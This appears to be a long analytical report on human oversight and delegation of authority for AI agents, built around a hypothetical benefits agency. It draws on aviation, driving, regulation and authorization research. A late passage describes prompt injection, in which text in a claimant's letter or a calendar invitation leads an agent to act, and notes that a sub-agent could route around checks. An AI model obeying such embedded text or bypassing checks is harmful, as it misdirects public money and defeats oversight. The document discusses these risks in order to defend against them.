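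Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it does so more than twice as often as people interrupt it. This helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but not when it is confident and wrong.

*The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approve 93 per cent of the agent's requests. This figure is hard to interpret, though critics of human approval like such figures. If 2 per cent of requests are harmful, a user who refuses 7 per cent might be stopping all of the harmful ones or none. Coders can undo many changes in seconds, and the work is usually their own. The same habits would be more worrying at the benefits agency, where a caseworker approves payments that affect other people.

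### Control without approving each action

If experienced users stop approving each action, they may still have control of another kind. Philosophers and engineers call it meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. The standard definition comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and has two conditions:

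- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: its behaviour can be traced to at least one person, somewhere in its design or use, who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

Approval is not part of either condition. Suppose a caseworker approves every repayment demand, but the agent sends them to recently bereaved families because nobody told it to wait. The system fails the tracking condition because it doesn't respond to a reason that people at the agency care about. Now suppose the agent pays small shortfalls without approval for each one, within limits set by a manager who has tested it, knows where it makes mistakes and is responsible for the results. That arrangement could meet both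 conditions.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to turn this into something that designers can use. He derives nine principles from work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare. The most useful is the distinction between proximal control, by people close to the machine's operation, and distal control, by people who shape it from further away over a longer time. He places them in three layers, which would look something like this at the benefits agency:

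| Layer | Who | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| The technology and its users | Caseworkers and a remote supervisor | Single payments, and whether the agent keeps running |
| Design and preparation | Software team, trainers and the manager who sets limits | The agent's tools and instructions, and what staff know |
| Regulation and society | Legislators, courts and the public | Who is entitled to money, and what software may decide |

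An assessor can go through the layers and ask who in each one understands the agent, what they can change and how quickly. Calvert also wants the assessment to continue after deployment. If caseworkers keep finding that the agent mishandles bereavements, the software team should change the agent's instructions (he calls this explicit distal updating), while the caseworkers learn from experience where it goes wrong (implicit proximal updating). Another of his principles is redundancy, which the original theory lacks. At the agency, this could be a separate program that blocks payments above a daily total, whatever the agent or its reviewer decides.

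The usual objection is that nobody can measure the two conditions. Calvert himself reports complaints that the concept is too abstract and that people have tried to apply it in divergent ways. Which reasons are relevant is a moral question, and people at the same agency may disagree about it. The fraud team wants to recover overpayments quickly, while a welfare adviser thinks hardship should delay recovery. Understanding is also a matter of degree. Calvert and his colleagues earlier proposed a way to score how much control each person involved with an automated car can exert, but somebody must still decide what score is high enough.

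Chirgwin argues that no existing framework treats human decision authority as something to design and measure. She proposes an index that combines how clear people's roles are, how mentally demanding their work is and whether they feel safe to speak up. Nobody has validated the index, and her comparison of two mining control rooms offers an illustration rather than data.

Partial tests still seem possible. They can reveal that the agency lacks meaningful control, though they can't prove that it has it. To test tracking, the agency could give the agent pairs of cases that differ only in one fact that ought to matter, such as a recent death in the family, and see whether its behaviour changes. To test tracing, it could ask the responsible manager to predict what the agent will do in 50 unusual cases. If he gets half of them wrong, he doesn't understand the agent well enough to answer for it.

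### Green's argument against oversight rules

Legislators often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring human oversight. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies require. Second, because everyone assumes that they can, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency whose software makes unreliable decisions can point to the official who signs them, and when something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of whoever bought the software.

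Green wants to shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need approval to go ahead.

One reply is that the evidence mostly concerns oversight where reviewers have too many cases and too little time, and that better arrangements might work. Green's proposal is compatible with this, since it allows any form of oversight that an agency can show to be effective. But few agencies run the tests needed to show that.

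Another reply is that a person does more than catch errors. A claimant can tell a caseworker something the database has no field for, such as that a former husband still receives the letters, while a public review before deployment can't consider individual cases. This seems right, but it supports giving claimants someone to talk to who can change the outcome, not having someone approve each payment before it is sent.

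Defenders can also say that governments will buy the software anyway, so dropping the oversight rule would only deprive claimants of a legal ground for complaint. That depends on whether parliament would have permitted automated repayment demands without the promise of human review. If it would have, a weak rule is probably better than none. If not, Green's objection is serious, because the agency might not have had the system without that promise.

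Ghanem avoids part of the dispute by asking less of people. He thinks they should decide what the system is supposed to do, answer for it, and be able to halt it, none of which involves approving single actions. Some financial regulators appear to take a similar view. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider it more important to retain overall accountability. But Green's worry could apply here too, because a senior manager who answers for a system but can't realistically refuse to deploy it provides the same false comfort as a caseworker who can't refuse a payment.

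### Article 14 and the FCA report

The European Union's AI Act regulates high-risk systems, and Article 14 sets its rules on human oversight. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

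- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules cover most of the premises of the argument for approval, but they barely address time, unless "support" includes enough colleagues to share the work. They also concern what overseers are able to do, not how many errors they catch. Even if the provider supplies a good interface and a warning about automation bias, the caseworker may still approve everything.

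Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

High-risk uses include deciding who is entitled to public benefits and reclaiming benefits already paid, so Article 14 would probably cover the agency's agent once the duties take effect. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

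The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms, took a less prescriptive approach. Its report *AI in financial services*, published on 19 October 2026, gives examples of good and poor practice but sets no new rules. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* summarises the report as saying that firms should maintain meaningful human oversight rather than treat it as a box-ticking exercise, and that senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand the AI risks in their own areas. Some firms had deployed tools before deciding who would govern them. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision, and rules added later left gaps in accountability.

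The FCA leaves firms to decide what is proportionate, so a lot depends on the evidence they can produce. According to a law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the regulator will probably want a firm to explain who oversees its AI day to day and who is ultimately accountable for it. A firm could name both people without knowing whether the day-to-day overseer catches the AI's mistakes. A firm that has tested its reviewers would be much better placed to show that their oversight is more than a formality.

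So far the FCA has mostly applied its approach to AI that helps people decide. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The respondents aren't representative of the whole sector. The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned, judged that the senior managers regime works well for such AI, but that more autonomous systems could make it harder to identify who is responsible and to keep meaningful control, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026).

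### Fewer approvals, earlier judgements and planted errors

The simplest way to give reviewers more time is to ask them less often. Hospitals have tried this with the warnings that doctors see when they prescribe drugs that interact. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno and colleagues, 2009) compared two American hospitals. At the first, every warning interrupted the doctor in the same way. The second ranked warnings by severity, and the mildest didn't interrupt. Doctors at the second hospital heeded 29 per cent of the moderately severe warnings, nearly three times the 10 per cent heeded at the first. That rate is still low, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

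Ghanem uses five criteria to choose which actions need approval: how much harm a mistake would do, how quickly somebody can undo it, whether there is time for a review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary could manipulate the inputs. Reversibility matters most. The agent acts alone within limits set by an accountable person, and people check a sample of its actions afterwards. An agency that considers only the size of a payment would overlook manipulation. Claimants upload their own documents, so a fraudster who learned the approval threshold could submit forged payslips that each produce a payment just below it.

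For the approvals that remain, the reviewer can form her own judgement before she sees the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first, with 199 participants and a simulated AI that gave advice on meals. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the AI gave its answer and an explanation, though the designs that helped them most were also the ones they liked least.

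Asking people to decide before they see an AI's answer may only make them more stubborn. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first took no longer, but they were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. A caseworker who must work out an entitlement before seeing the agent's figure, however, does all the work the agent was meant to save her. That makes sense for an 18,000-euro repayment demand but hardly for a 640-euro payment.

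By planting errors, the agency can measure how many each reviewer catches. This should also help reviewers notice errors, because it makes them less rare. If the agency plants three a day for 20 working days and a caseworker catches 36 of the 60, her estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, with a plausible range of about 47 to 71 per cent. A month of testing therefore gives only a rough figure for one person, and the agency would do better to pool results across a team.

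The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's own. To measure this, Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which a reviewer misses the machine's real errors by the rate at which she misses independently planted ones. A ratio of 1 means that the machine's errors are no harder for her to spot than the planted ones. Suppose she misses 20 per cent of the errors her colleagues invent, but a thorough audit of payments she has approved shows that she misses 50 per cent of the agent's, a ratio of 2.5. Judging by the planted errors alone, the agency would believe that she catches 80 per cent of errors, enough to justify review when an error costs 500 euros. She actually catches 50 per cent of the agent's errors, well short of the rate needed. The agency can reduce this problem by planting mistakes the agent has made, and it should repeat the audit whenever engineers change the model.

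## Who may change the allocation: handover, override and conflicting orders

If an audit shows that reviewers miss half of the agent's errors, the benefits agency will want to reduce the agent's authority. Someone then needs change authority, the right to alter who holds which share of the work. A caseworker might have control authority over payments up to 1,000 euros, while only the regional manager can hand those payments to the agent or take them back.

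On most days nobody uses the authority to change who is in control. It matters more in an emergency, when the party in control often can no longer cope. If the agent starts paying the wrong people on a Friday evening, a clerk who has no right to switch it off can only phone someone who does, and the agent will keep paying until that person answers and switches it off.

### Proposing a change and imposing one

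*Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs* (Saget, Legras and Coppin, 2008) describes the choice of operating mode as a second level of authority. A drone might have three ways to land: the operator flies it by remote control, it lands itself and nobody can intervene, or it lands itself unless the operator disconnects the autopilot. Each mode determines who does what during the landing, but someone still has to choose the mode, and the operator and the machine might choose different ones.

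Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, give the usual names for the three possible arrangements. With adjustable autonomy, only the person may change how much the machine does. She can anticipate trouble and take over, but she may react too slowly or make things worse. With adaptive autonomy, only the machine may change it, which is faster but leaves the person unable to step in when she believes the machine is wrong. With mixed initiative, either may change it, so the designers need a rule for disagreements.

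A machine may also be allowed to propose a change but not to impose one. In HAVEit, a European project that built highly automated test cars and trucks around 2010, the driver could choose among three modes, and the automation could normally only suggest a different one. However, it could start passing control back to the driver on its own if it met conditions it couldn't handle or detected that the driver was drowsy or distracted. It could also take more control if a crash was imminent or the driver ignored repeated requests to take over.

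The right to impose a change also comes in degrees. In Tessier and Dehais's account, a party with access can use something, such as a vehicle's steering, only when it is free. A party with pre-emption can take it from the other, and a party with a control guarantee can keep it because the other can't take it back. If both have pre-emption, they can keep taking control from each other indefinitely.

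### When neither side acts, or both do

Flemisch and colleagues describe two failures that can follow when people and machines have different information about who is in charge. In a control deficit, the driver believes the automation is driving while the software has registered that the driver is, so neither does enough. In a control surplus, both act as if they were in charge.

In a car, a deficit is worse than a surplus, because a car that nobody steers may crash, while a surplus mostly annoys the driver and ends once the automation yields. The reverse may be true of payments. If the agent and the caseworker each leave a 640-euro payment to the other, somebody can still send it the next day. If they both send it, the agency has to recover 640 euros from a claimant who may have spent the money.

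Tessier and Dehais report an experiment that produced a surplus. Thirteen people each operated a ground robot remotely and took manual control to identify a target. While they were in control, the experimenters triggered a battery fault, which made the robot start driving back to base. The screen signalled the change in three ways: the battery symbol turned orange, the control mode blinked, and the words "Back to base" appeared. Nine of the 13 operators didn't realise what had happened, and kept trying to steer the robot as it drove back. Eye tracking showed that they had kept looking at the camera picture and missed all three signals.

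In a second experiment, with 11 people, the screen replaced the camera picture for four seconds with a message about the battery and the return to base. Nine people gave control back to the robot at once. The other two understood the message but thought they had enough time to finish. The groups were small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a machine that takes control should interrupt what the person is looking at. An agency that announces a change in its agent's permissions by e-mail relies on the kind of signal that most of the first group missed.

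### The interlocked handover

HAVEit's designers tried to prevent deficits with an interlocked handover, in which a change of control counts as complete only when the party giving up control has clear evidence that the other has taken it. When the automation was approaching something it couldn't handle, the handover went like this:

1. The automation alerted the driver, before its ability declined, and asked him to take over.
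2. It kept driving while it looked for evidence that he had done so. Hands on the wheel, pressure on the wheel or a pedal, or the press of a button for a lower level of automation all counted.
3. Once it had that evidence, it withdrew, and responsibility moved to the driver along with control.
4. If it couldn't hand over in time, it brought the vehicle to a safe stop and held it there until he took over.

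The project reported that drivers understood and accepted the handovers that the automation started. Step 2 is the weak point because a hand on the wheel shows that the driver is present but doesn't show that he has understood the road ahead. A button marked "I have taken over" has the same problem in an office. An AI agent that passes a difficult benefits claim to a caseworker could instead keep the claim open until she has recorded which question she needs to settle.

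Step 4 is also harder to copy than it looks, because an agency has to work out what a safe stop would be. If the agent halts halfway through updating household size in 1,140 records, some claimants will have the new figure and others the old one, and the next payment run will use both. The agent should finish the batch or undo it before stopping. Even then, a long stop harms claimants, who still need their rent money.

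### The argument for a human final say

HAVEit's automation took control without asking when a crash was imminent, which conflicts with a popular principle. Designers of "human-centred automation" usually hold that a person must have final authority over the machine. Their case can be set out like this:

1. A person is responsible for the safety of the system.
2. It is unfair to hold someone responsible for what she had no authority to decide.
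3. Machines make mistakes that their designers didn't foresee, and a person on the spot can notice and correct them.
4. A machine that takes authority for itself removes her chance to do so.
5. So a person must always have the final say.

Premise 1 is often a matter of law. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, for example, requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, but a legal duty doesn't ensure that they can react in time. Premise 2 is sound, but the rule it comes from also requires that authority not exceed ability, so it doesn't support leaving a decision with someone who can't make it in time. Premise 3 is true in many situations but not all, and premise 4 is true only if she can't take control back. The argument therefore supports giving a human the final say in most cases, but not in all.

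Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, make the case for exceptions. They compare a car that warns a driver who has failed to brake with a car that brakes by itself. In both cars, a computer must recognise the danger and detect that the driver isn't braking. The warning works only if the driver then reacts in time:

chance that braking prevents the crash = P(danger recognised) × P(lack of braking detected)

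chance that a warning prevents it = the same × P(driver reacts in time)

If the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.70, automatic braking prevents about 94 of every 100 crashes and a warning prevents about 66. Automatic braking can never do worse than a warning on this measure, because the third probability can't exceed 1.

But the computer will also sometimes detect danger where there is none. This happens equally often in both cars, but a needless warning is a nuisance, while needless braking may cause a rear-end crash. Suppose there are a million safe moments for every 100 real emergencies, and the computer misclassifies one safe moment in 1,000 as an emergency. It will then brake needlessly about 990 times and prevent 28 more crashes than a warning would. If we ignore the harm from false warnings, automatic braking is worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 35 needless brakings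 causes an equally serious crash. Inagaki and Sheridan recognise this danger but don't weigh it against the crashes prevented, so their conclusion that machine-initiated control is "indispensable" is a little stronger than their formulas support.

Automatic braking can also reduce false alarms, because a car that brakes by itself can wait longer to gather information than one that must leave time for a driver to react.

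Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer can warn her, stiffen the steering wheel so that she has to push harder (soft protection), or briefly ignore her steering (hard protection). Hard protection prevents the most crashes but does the most harm when the computer is wrong, because she can't override it by pushing harder.

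In simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but didn't fully accept hard protection. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so false alarms can't explain their reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but won't let it stop them from doing what they want. They recommend letting the driver take authority back from the machine, as soft protection does. At the benefits agency, software could block a caseworker's payment to an account it flags as probably fraudulent, but release the money if she confirms the payment and gives a reason.

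### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. The Tupolev's crew had received opposite orders from a controller in Zurich and from their onboard equipment.

The equipment was TCAS, a collision avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. It first warns pilots of traffic. If a collision still threatens, the systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one orders its crew to climb and the other orders its crew to descend. The pilots then fly the manoeuvre themselves.

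*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet when that minute began.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders a climb as the crew begins to descend | TCAS orders a descent, which the captain begins about two seconds later |
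| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew tells Zurich that it is descending on a TCAS order |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. The co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down". The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the controls, but a second later the controller repeated his order, and they continued down.

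The controller was working alone, and he had to use two screens about ten feet apart because a delayed Airbus needed his help to land elsewhere. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert on his radar. It had also disabled the main telephone line, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't reach him. He was busy with the Airbus when the Boeing's crew reported its descent.

People had the final say throughout, but this didn't help the Tupolev's pilots choose between the controller's order and the one from TCAS. Their documents didn't settle the matter either. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important, and the TCAS maker's guide described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control. The Boeing's operator had trained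 its crews to follow TCAS whatever the controller said, and both crews acted as they had been trained.

A consistent rule of "controller first" would not have prevented the crash. The controller had given no order to the Boeing, so its crew would still have followed TCAS and descended, and the Tupolev's crew would still have obeyed the controller and descended too. "TCAS first" would probably have separated them, because only TCAS had coordinated what both aircraft should do. The BFU recommended that rule to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) three months after the crash. ICAO now agrees with it, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a website for pilots.

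Pilots under this rule fly the aircraft but are supposed to do what the machine orders, so they have little say in the decision. That is hard to reconcile with the principle that humans should have the final say, which an incident in Japan in January 2001 partly supports. A Tokyo controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its pilots obeyed him although TCAS had ordered a climb, while the other aircraft was descending on a TCAS order. The two crews could see each other and swerved in time, though the manoeuvre seriously injured nine people on the 747. The pilots' judgement prevented a collision, but people had put both aircraft in danger by overruling the machine.

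### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Hard turns can drain enough blood from a fighter pilot's brain to cause unconsciousness, leaving the pilot unable to obey any order. A pilot who is awake may be disoriented or too intent on a target to notice the ground. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control and pulls the aircraft up. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014. Air Combat Command's published design rules require it to manoeuvre automatically, but only when a collision would otherwise happen, so it waits as long as it can. In its first rescue, the pilot was diving steeply to fire at a ground target. The programme's manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the system acted "at the very last possible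 second". Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes another case, in which the system recovered the aircraft of a trainee who had lost consciousness.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and neither count shows how often it pulled up needlessly. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such deaths also deserves some caution. But the trainee's case alone refutes the strict version of the final-say argument, since he could neither give an order nor approve one.

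If giving people the final say means that a machine may never act without a person's order, Auto GCAS violates that principle. The system is compatible with a looser version, in which a person who is able to take control back may do so, because the pilot can override it, as Defence Blog reports. In Tessier and Dehais's terms, Auto GCAS has pre-emption without a control guarantee, meaning that it can take control from the pilot but the pilot can take it back. The looser version is much easier to defend, although it allows a disoriented pilot to cancel the manoeuvre that would save him.

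Auto GCAS is also an unusually easy case for override. Almost no pilot wants to hit the ground, the system does only one thing, and the right action is nearly always to pull up. A benefits agent that overruled a caseworker would usually be taking a side in a disagreement about what the claimant should get. It would rarely be doing what she would have done herself, as Auto GCAS does when it pulls up for an unconscious pilot.

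### Authority that follows the information

In these aviation cases, the best party to decide was the one with the right information at that moment. *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff, 2026) turns this into a rule for warehouses and ports, where a central control system directs self-driving vehicles among conveyors, cranes and manual stations. The central system has data on the whole site that may be out of date, while each vehicle has current data on only its surroundings.

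Their framework gives authority to one or the other according to how recent and consistent the central system's information is, and how well the equipment that the vehicle is approaching reports its own state:

| Central system's information | Equipment that reports its state well | Equipment that reports little |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Vehicle follows the central system | Vehicle decides the final approach, then reports back |
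| Poor | Vehicle relies on its own sensors and flags the problem | Vehicle halts, raises an alarm and waits for clearance |

Authority can pass from the central system to the vehicle when the vehicle comes within a set distance of the equipment, when its sensor readings differ from the central system's data by more than a set amount, or when the central system's last update is too old. Authority returns to the central system when the job is finished or the vehicle detects that it is stuck. The receiving side has to acknowledge each transfer, as in HAVEit.

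Markaj and colleagues also classify deadlocks, in which vehicles block each other, by the state of authority. If no party has authority, the vehicles should halt and call for help. If authority is being transferred, they need acknowledgement of the transfer. If the parties have authority but act on incompatible information, someone has to correct the information, and the vehicle's sensors take precedence close to the equipment.

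In their simulation, the central system sends two vehicles to a transfer point that it wrongly treats as ready. With fixed authority, both vehicles commit and are deadlocked after 12 seconds. With the framework, the first vehicle comes close enough after 7 seconds to take over the decision. Its sensor data corrects the central system's error, the central system holds the second vehicle back, and both deliveries succeed. The simulation covers one scenario, chosen to show the problem. The researchers set the thresholds by hand and assumed that the software that transfers authority was reliable. They describe finding the right thresholds as the main unsolved problem.

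The benefits agency could apply the same idea by letting its agent pay shortfalls alone when the tax record is less than 30 days old and agrees with the claim file, and sending all other cases to a caseworker. Like the vehicle near the transfer point, a caseworker who spoke to the claimant this morning may have more current information. Unlike Bayesian delegation, which adjusts an agent's authority according to its past accuracy, this rule can take a case away from a highly accurate agent because the information in that case is poor.

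A limit on the age of information can't detect recent errors, such as an income figure that somebody mistyped yesterday. It also puts the authority to change the allocation where few people would look for it. Whoever raises the limit from 30 days to 90 gives the agent control of many more cases, although nobody has formally reassigned anything.

### Agents faster than their supervisors

Software agents, like the trading programs in the flash crash, can act faster than a supervisor can follow. The Future of Life Institute's *Human Control Principle* includes the argument that people will accept a machine's decisions as long as people would have made the same ones with enough time and information. A supervisor would then need to step in only when the machine's decision differs from the one people would have made, but nobody has a reliable way to tell her when that happens.

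This resembles Inagaki and Sheridan's reason for letting a car brake by itself when the car in front stops and the driver has too little time to react. But the supervisor of a payment agent has too little time because of the agent's speed, which her employer chose. A claimant who has waited three weeks for 640 euros would hardly notice if a slower agent took another hour. Susser (2022), in *Decision Time*, argues that designers of decision-making software have to consider when and how fast judgements ought to be made, or they will misjudge the benefits and drawbacks of automation.

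Suppose the agent sends five payments a second, averaging 640 euros each, and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to read an alert and stop the agent. By then it has sent 150 payments, worth 96,000 euros. Even if she reacts in 15 seconds, the agency loses control of 48,000 euros. If the agency limits the agent to 20 payments a minute, only ten payments go out in the full 30 seconds. If the agency holds every payment for an hour before release, she can stop all of them.

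Slowing the agent doesn't help when the urgency comes from outside, for example when a fraudster is submitting hundreds of forged claims a minute. Machine authority is then as justified as it is for braking, and a monitoring program should be able to freeze payments without asking. It shouldn't be able to restart them or raise the agent's limits, because those changes can nearly always wait for a person. The agency could adopt a general rule that software may reduce an agent's authority but only propose increasing it. A mistaken freeze still hurts claimants, so somebody should have to review it within hours.

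The agency also needs to decide in advance which order takes priority when two conflict. Head office may tell the agent to clear a backlog by Friday while a supervisor tells it to pause. Without a rule of priority, the agent is in the same position as the Tupolev's crew, and nobody can be sure which order it will follow. For payments, an order to stop should usually take priority over an order to continue, whoever gave them, until a named manager lifts it. As with a refused approval, the payment system itself should enforce the stop.

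## Passing authority down an organisation to agents and sub-agents

A payment system can enforce a stop or a spending limit only if each request shows whose authority it was made under. This is simple when a caseworker sends the payment herself, but harder when she gives the job to an agent that passes parts of it to other agents, called sub-agents. The payment request may then come from a sub-agent she doesn't know exists.

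### Five layers

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how to control what agents do with tools. They arrange the parties in five layers:

| Layer | Party | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user, whose request starts the work, or the person whose data it concerns | Caseworker, or claimant |
| 1 | The deployer, which chooses the tools, sets the rules and supplies the credentials | The agency |
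| 2 | The orchestrating agent, which plans the work and hands out parts of it | The benefits agent |
| 3 | Sub-agents | An agent that only prepares and sends payments |
| 4 | Tools | Payment system, claims database, e-mail account |

Surapani and colleagues treat the user as the source of legitimate authority, so every action should trace back to something a person at layer 0 delegated. This suits a personal assistant that books its owner's flights, but it suits an employer less well. A caseworker, for example, can spend public money only because her agency gave her that right, and the agency also set up the AI agent.

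The layers still work if we read them as limits that all apply at once. If the caseworker may approve up to 1,000 euros but the agency lets its agents pay no more than 300, her agent can pay only up to 300, even if she tells it to pay 900. If the agency lets its agents pay up to 5,000, her agent can still pay only up to 1,000.

### Two paths

Authority passes down from people to agents to tools, but information can come from anywhere, including claim files, tax records, letters and the results that sub-agents return. Surapani and colleagues recommend mapping the two separately, because some things appear on both maps. The agency's e-mail account, for example, is a tool that the agent has permission to read, but it is also full of text that nobody at the agency wrote.

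A letter from a claimant can be evidence for a decision without authorising anything. If she writes that she has moved, the agent has a reason to check her address. A demand that the agency pay her 900 euros today gives the agent no more permission to pay than it had before. A caseworker would see this at once, but a language model receives the caseworker's instructions and the claimant's letter as text in the same context, and it may follow a sentence in the letter as if the caseworker had written it.

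This is a case of the confused deputy problem, which the programmer Norm Hardy named in 1988. A program has legitimate authority, and somebody who lacks that authority induces the program to use it for them. The payment system can't detect the problem by checking credentials, because the agent's credentials are valid.

Some defences look for suspicious text, but a control can also work without recognising it. In an example from the review, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and text in one of the invitations leads the assistant to propose a different action. An independent check blocks the action because the user authorised the assistant only to read a calendar, and because the proposal came from text that an outsider wrote. The user can then review the blocked action and allow it once if she wants it.

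At a benefits agency, documents from outsiders are supposed to lead to payments, so a ban on any payment that a claimant's payslip has influenced would stop most of the agency's work. The agency would need a finer rule, perhaps that a payslip may change the amount of a payment but never the bank account it goes to.

### Seven requirements

Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements from the failures they found in the literature. They offer the list for criticism and don't claim it is complete.

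1. *Attribution*: every action must lead back through a verified chain of agents and people. A valid password or key isn't enough.
2. *Explicit delegation*: the grant of authority must state the permitted operations, objects, recipients, period and purpose, and how far others may pass it on, in a form that software can check.
3. *Attenuation*: no party may pass on more authority than it received.
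4. *Limits on combination*: the task must limit what an agent may learn by combining sources, as well as which sources it may open.
5. *Validity in time*: authority must end when the task ends or when somebody withdraws it, even if the credential hasn't expired.
6. *Enforcement at the moment of action*: a control outside the model must be able to refuse or change an action before it happens.
7. *Tamper-resistant records* that lead back to a person.

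Explicit delegation is difficult because people give agents tasks in ordinary language. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, and the orchestrating agent gives a sub-agent permission to spend up to 1,500 dollars. Software can check the amount, the destination and the date, but it can't easily check whether the fare is the cheapest, so a fare of 1,400 dollars would pass even if another airline charged 847.

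Somebody has to translate the request into limits. If the model does this, it writes its own limits, and text that misleads it about the task can also widen its permissions. The user could approve a readable version of the limits before the agent acts, but this takes time and attention. The agency could instead write templates for common jobs such as paying a shortfall. Templates probably suit a benefits agency better than a personal assistant, because the agency's tasks repeat.

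The requirement about combining information covers secrets that no single record reveals. One of the agency's sub-agents might read changes of postcode while another reads payments to women's refuges. Each may have a good reason to see its own records, so a check on each request separately would allow both, but together the records could show where a woman who has fled her husband now lives.

The review illustrates validity in time with a user who lets an agent query a database for an hour but withdraws permission after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 should fail, even though the hour isn't over. Bucci and Lu point out that a withdrawal can also arrive while an action is under way. The agency therefore has to decide beforehand whether a half-finished action may continue, and how to record it.

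The difficulty in enforcement is deciding where to put the check. A check close to the model can take account of the task and the documents that influenced the agent, but a sub-agent can bypass it by calling the payment system by another route. A check at the payment system is much harder to avoid, but it may have only a valid credential, an account number and an amount to go on. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places. Bucci and Lu add that the system should refuse the request if a check can't be completed, for instance because the network is down.

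Thorough checks also take time, perhaps a tenth of a second each. For a job with 200 tool calls, that adds 20 seconds, which matters more to a company whose customers are waiting on a web page than to a benefits agency.

### Which requirements existing systems meet

Surapani and colleagues applied their list to three arrangements. The first connects an agent to tools inside one organisation, using the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for such connections, and OAuth 2.1, a draft standard for giving a program limited access to an account. The second is Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial service for running agents. In the third, an agent at one organisation gives work to an agent at another, and the two organisations share no identity system, rules or logs.

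| Requirement | Model Context Protocol with OAuth | Amazon Bedrock Agents | Two organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Explicit delegation | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Attenuation | None | None | None |
| Limits on combination | None | None | None |
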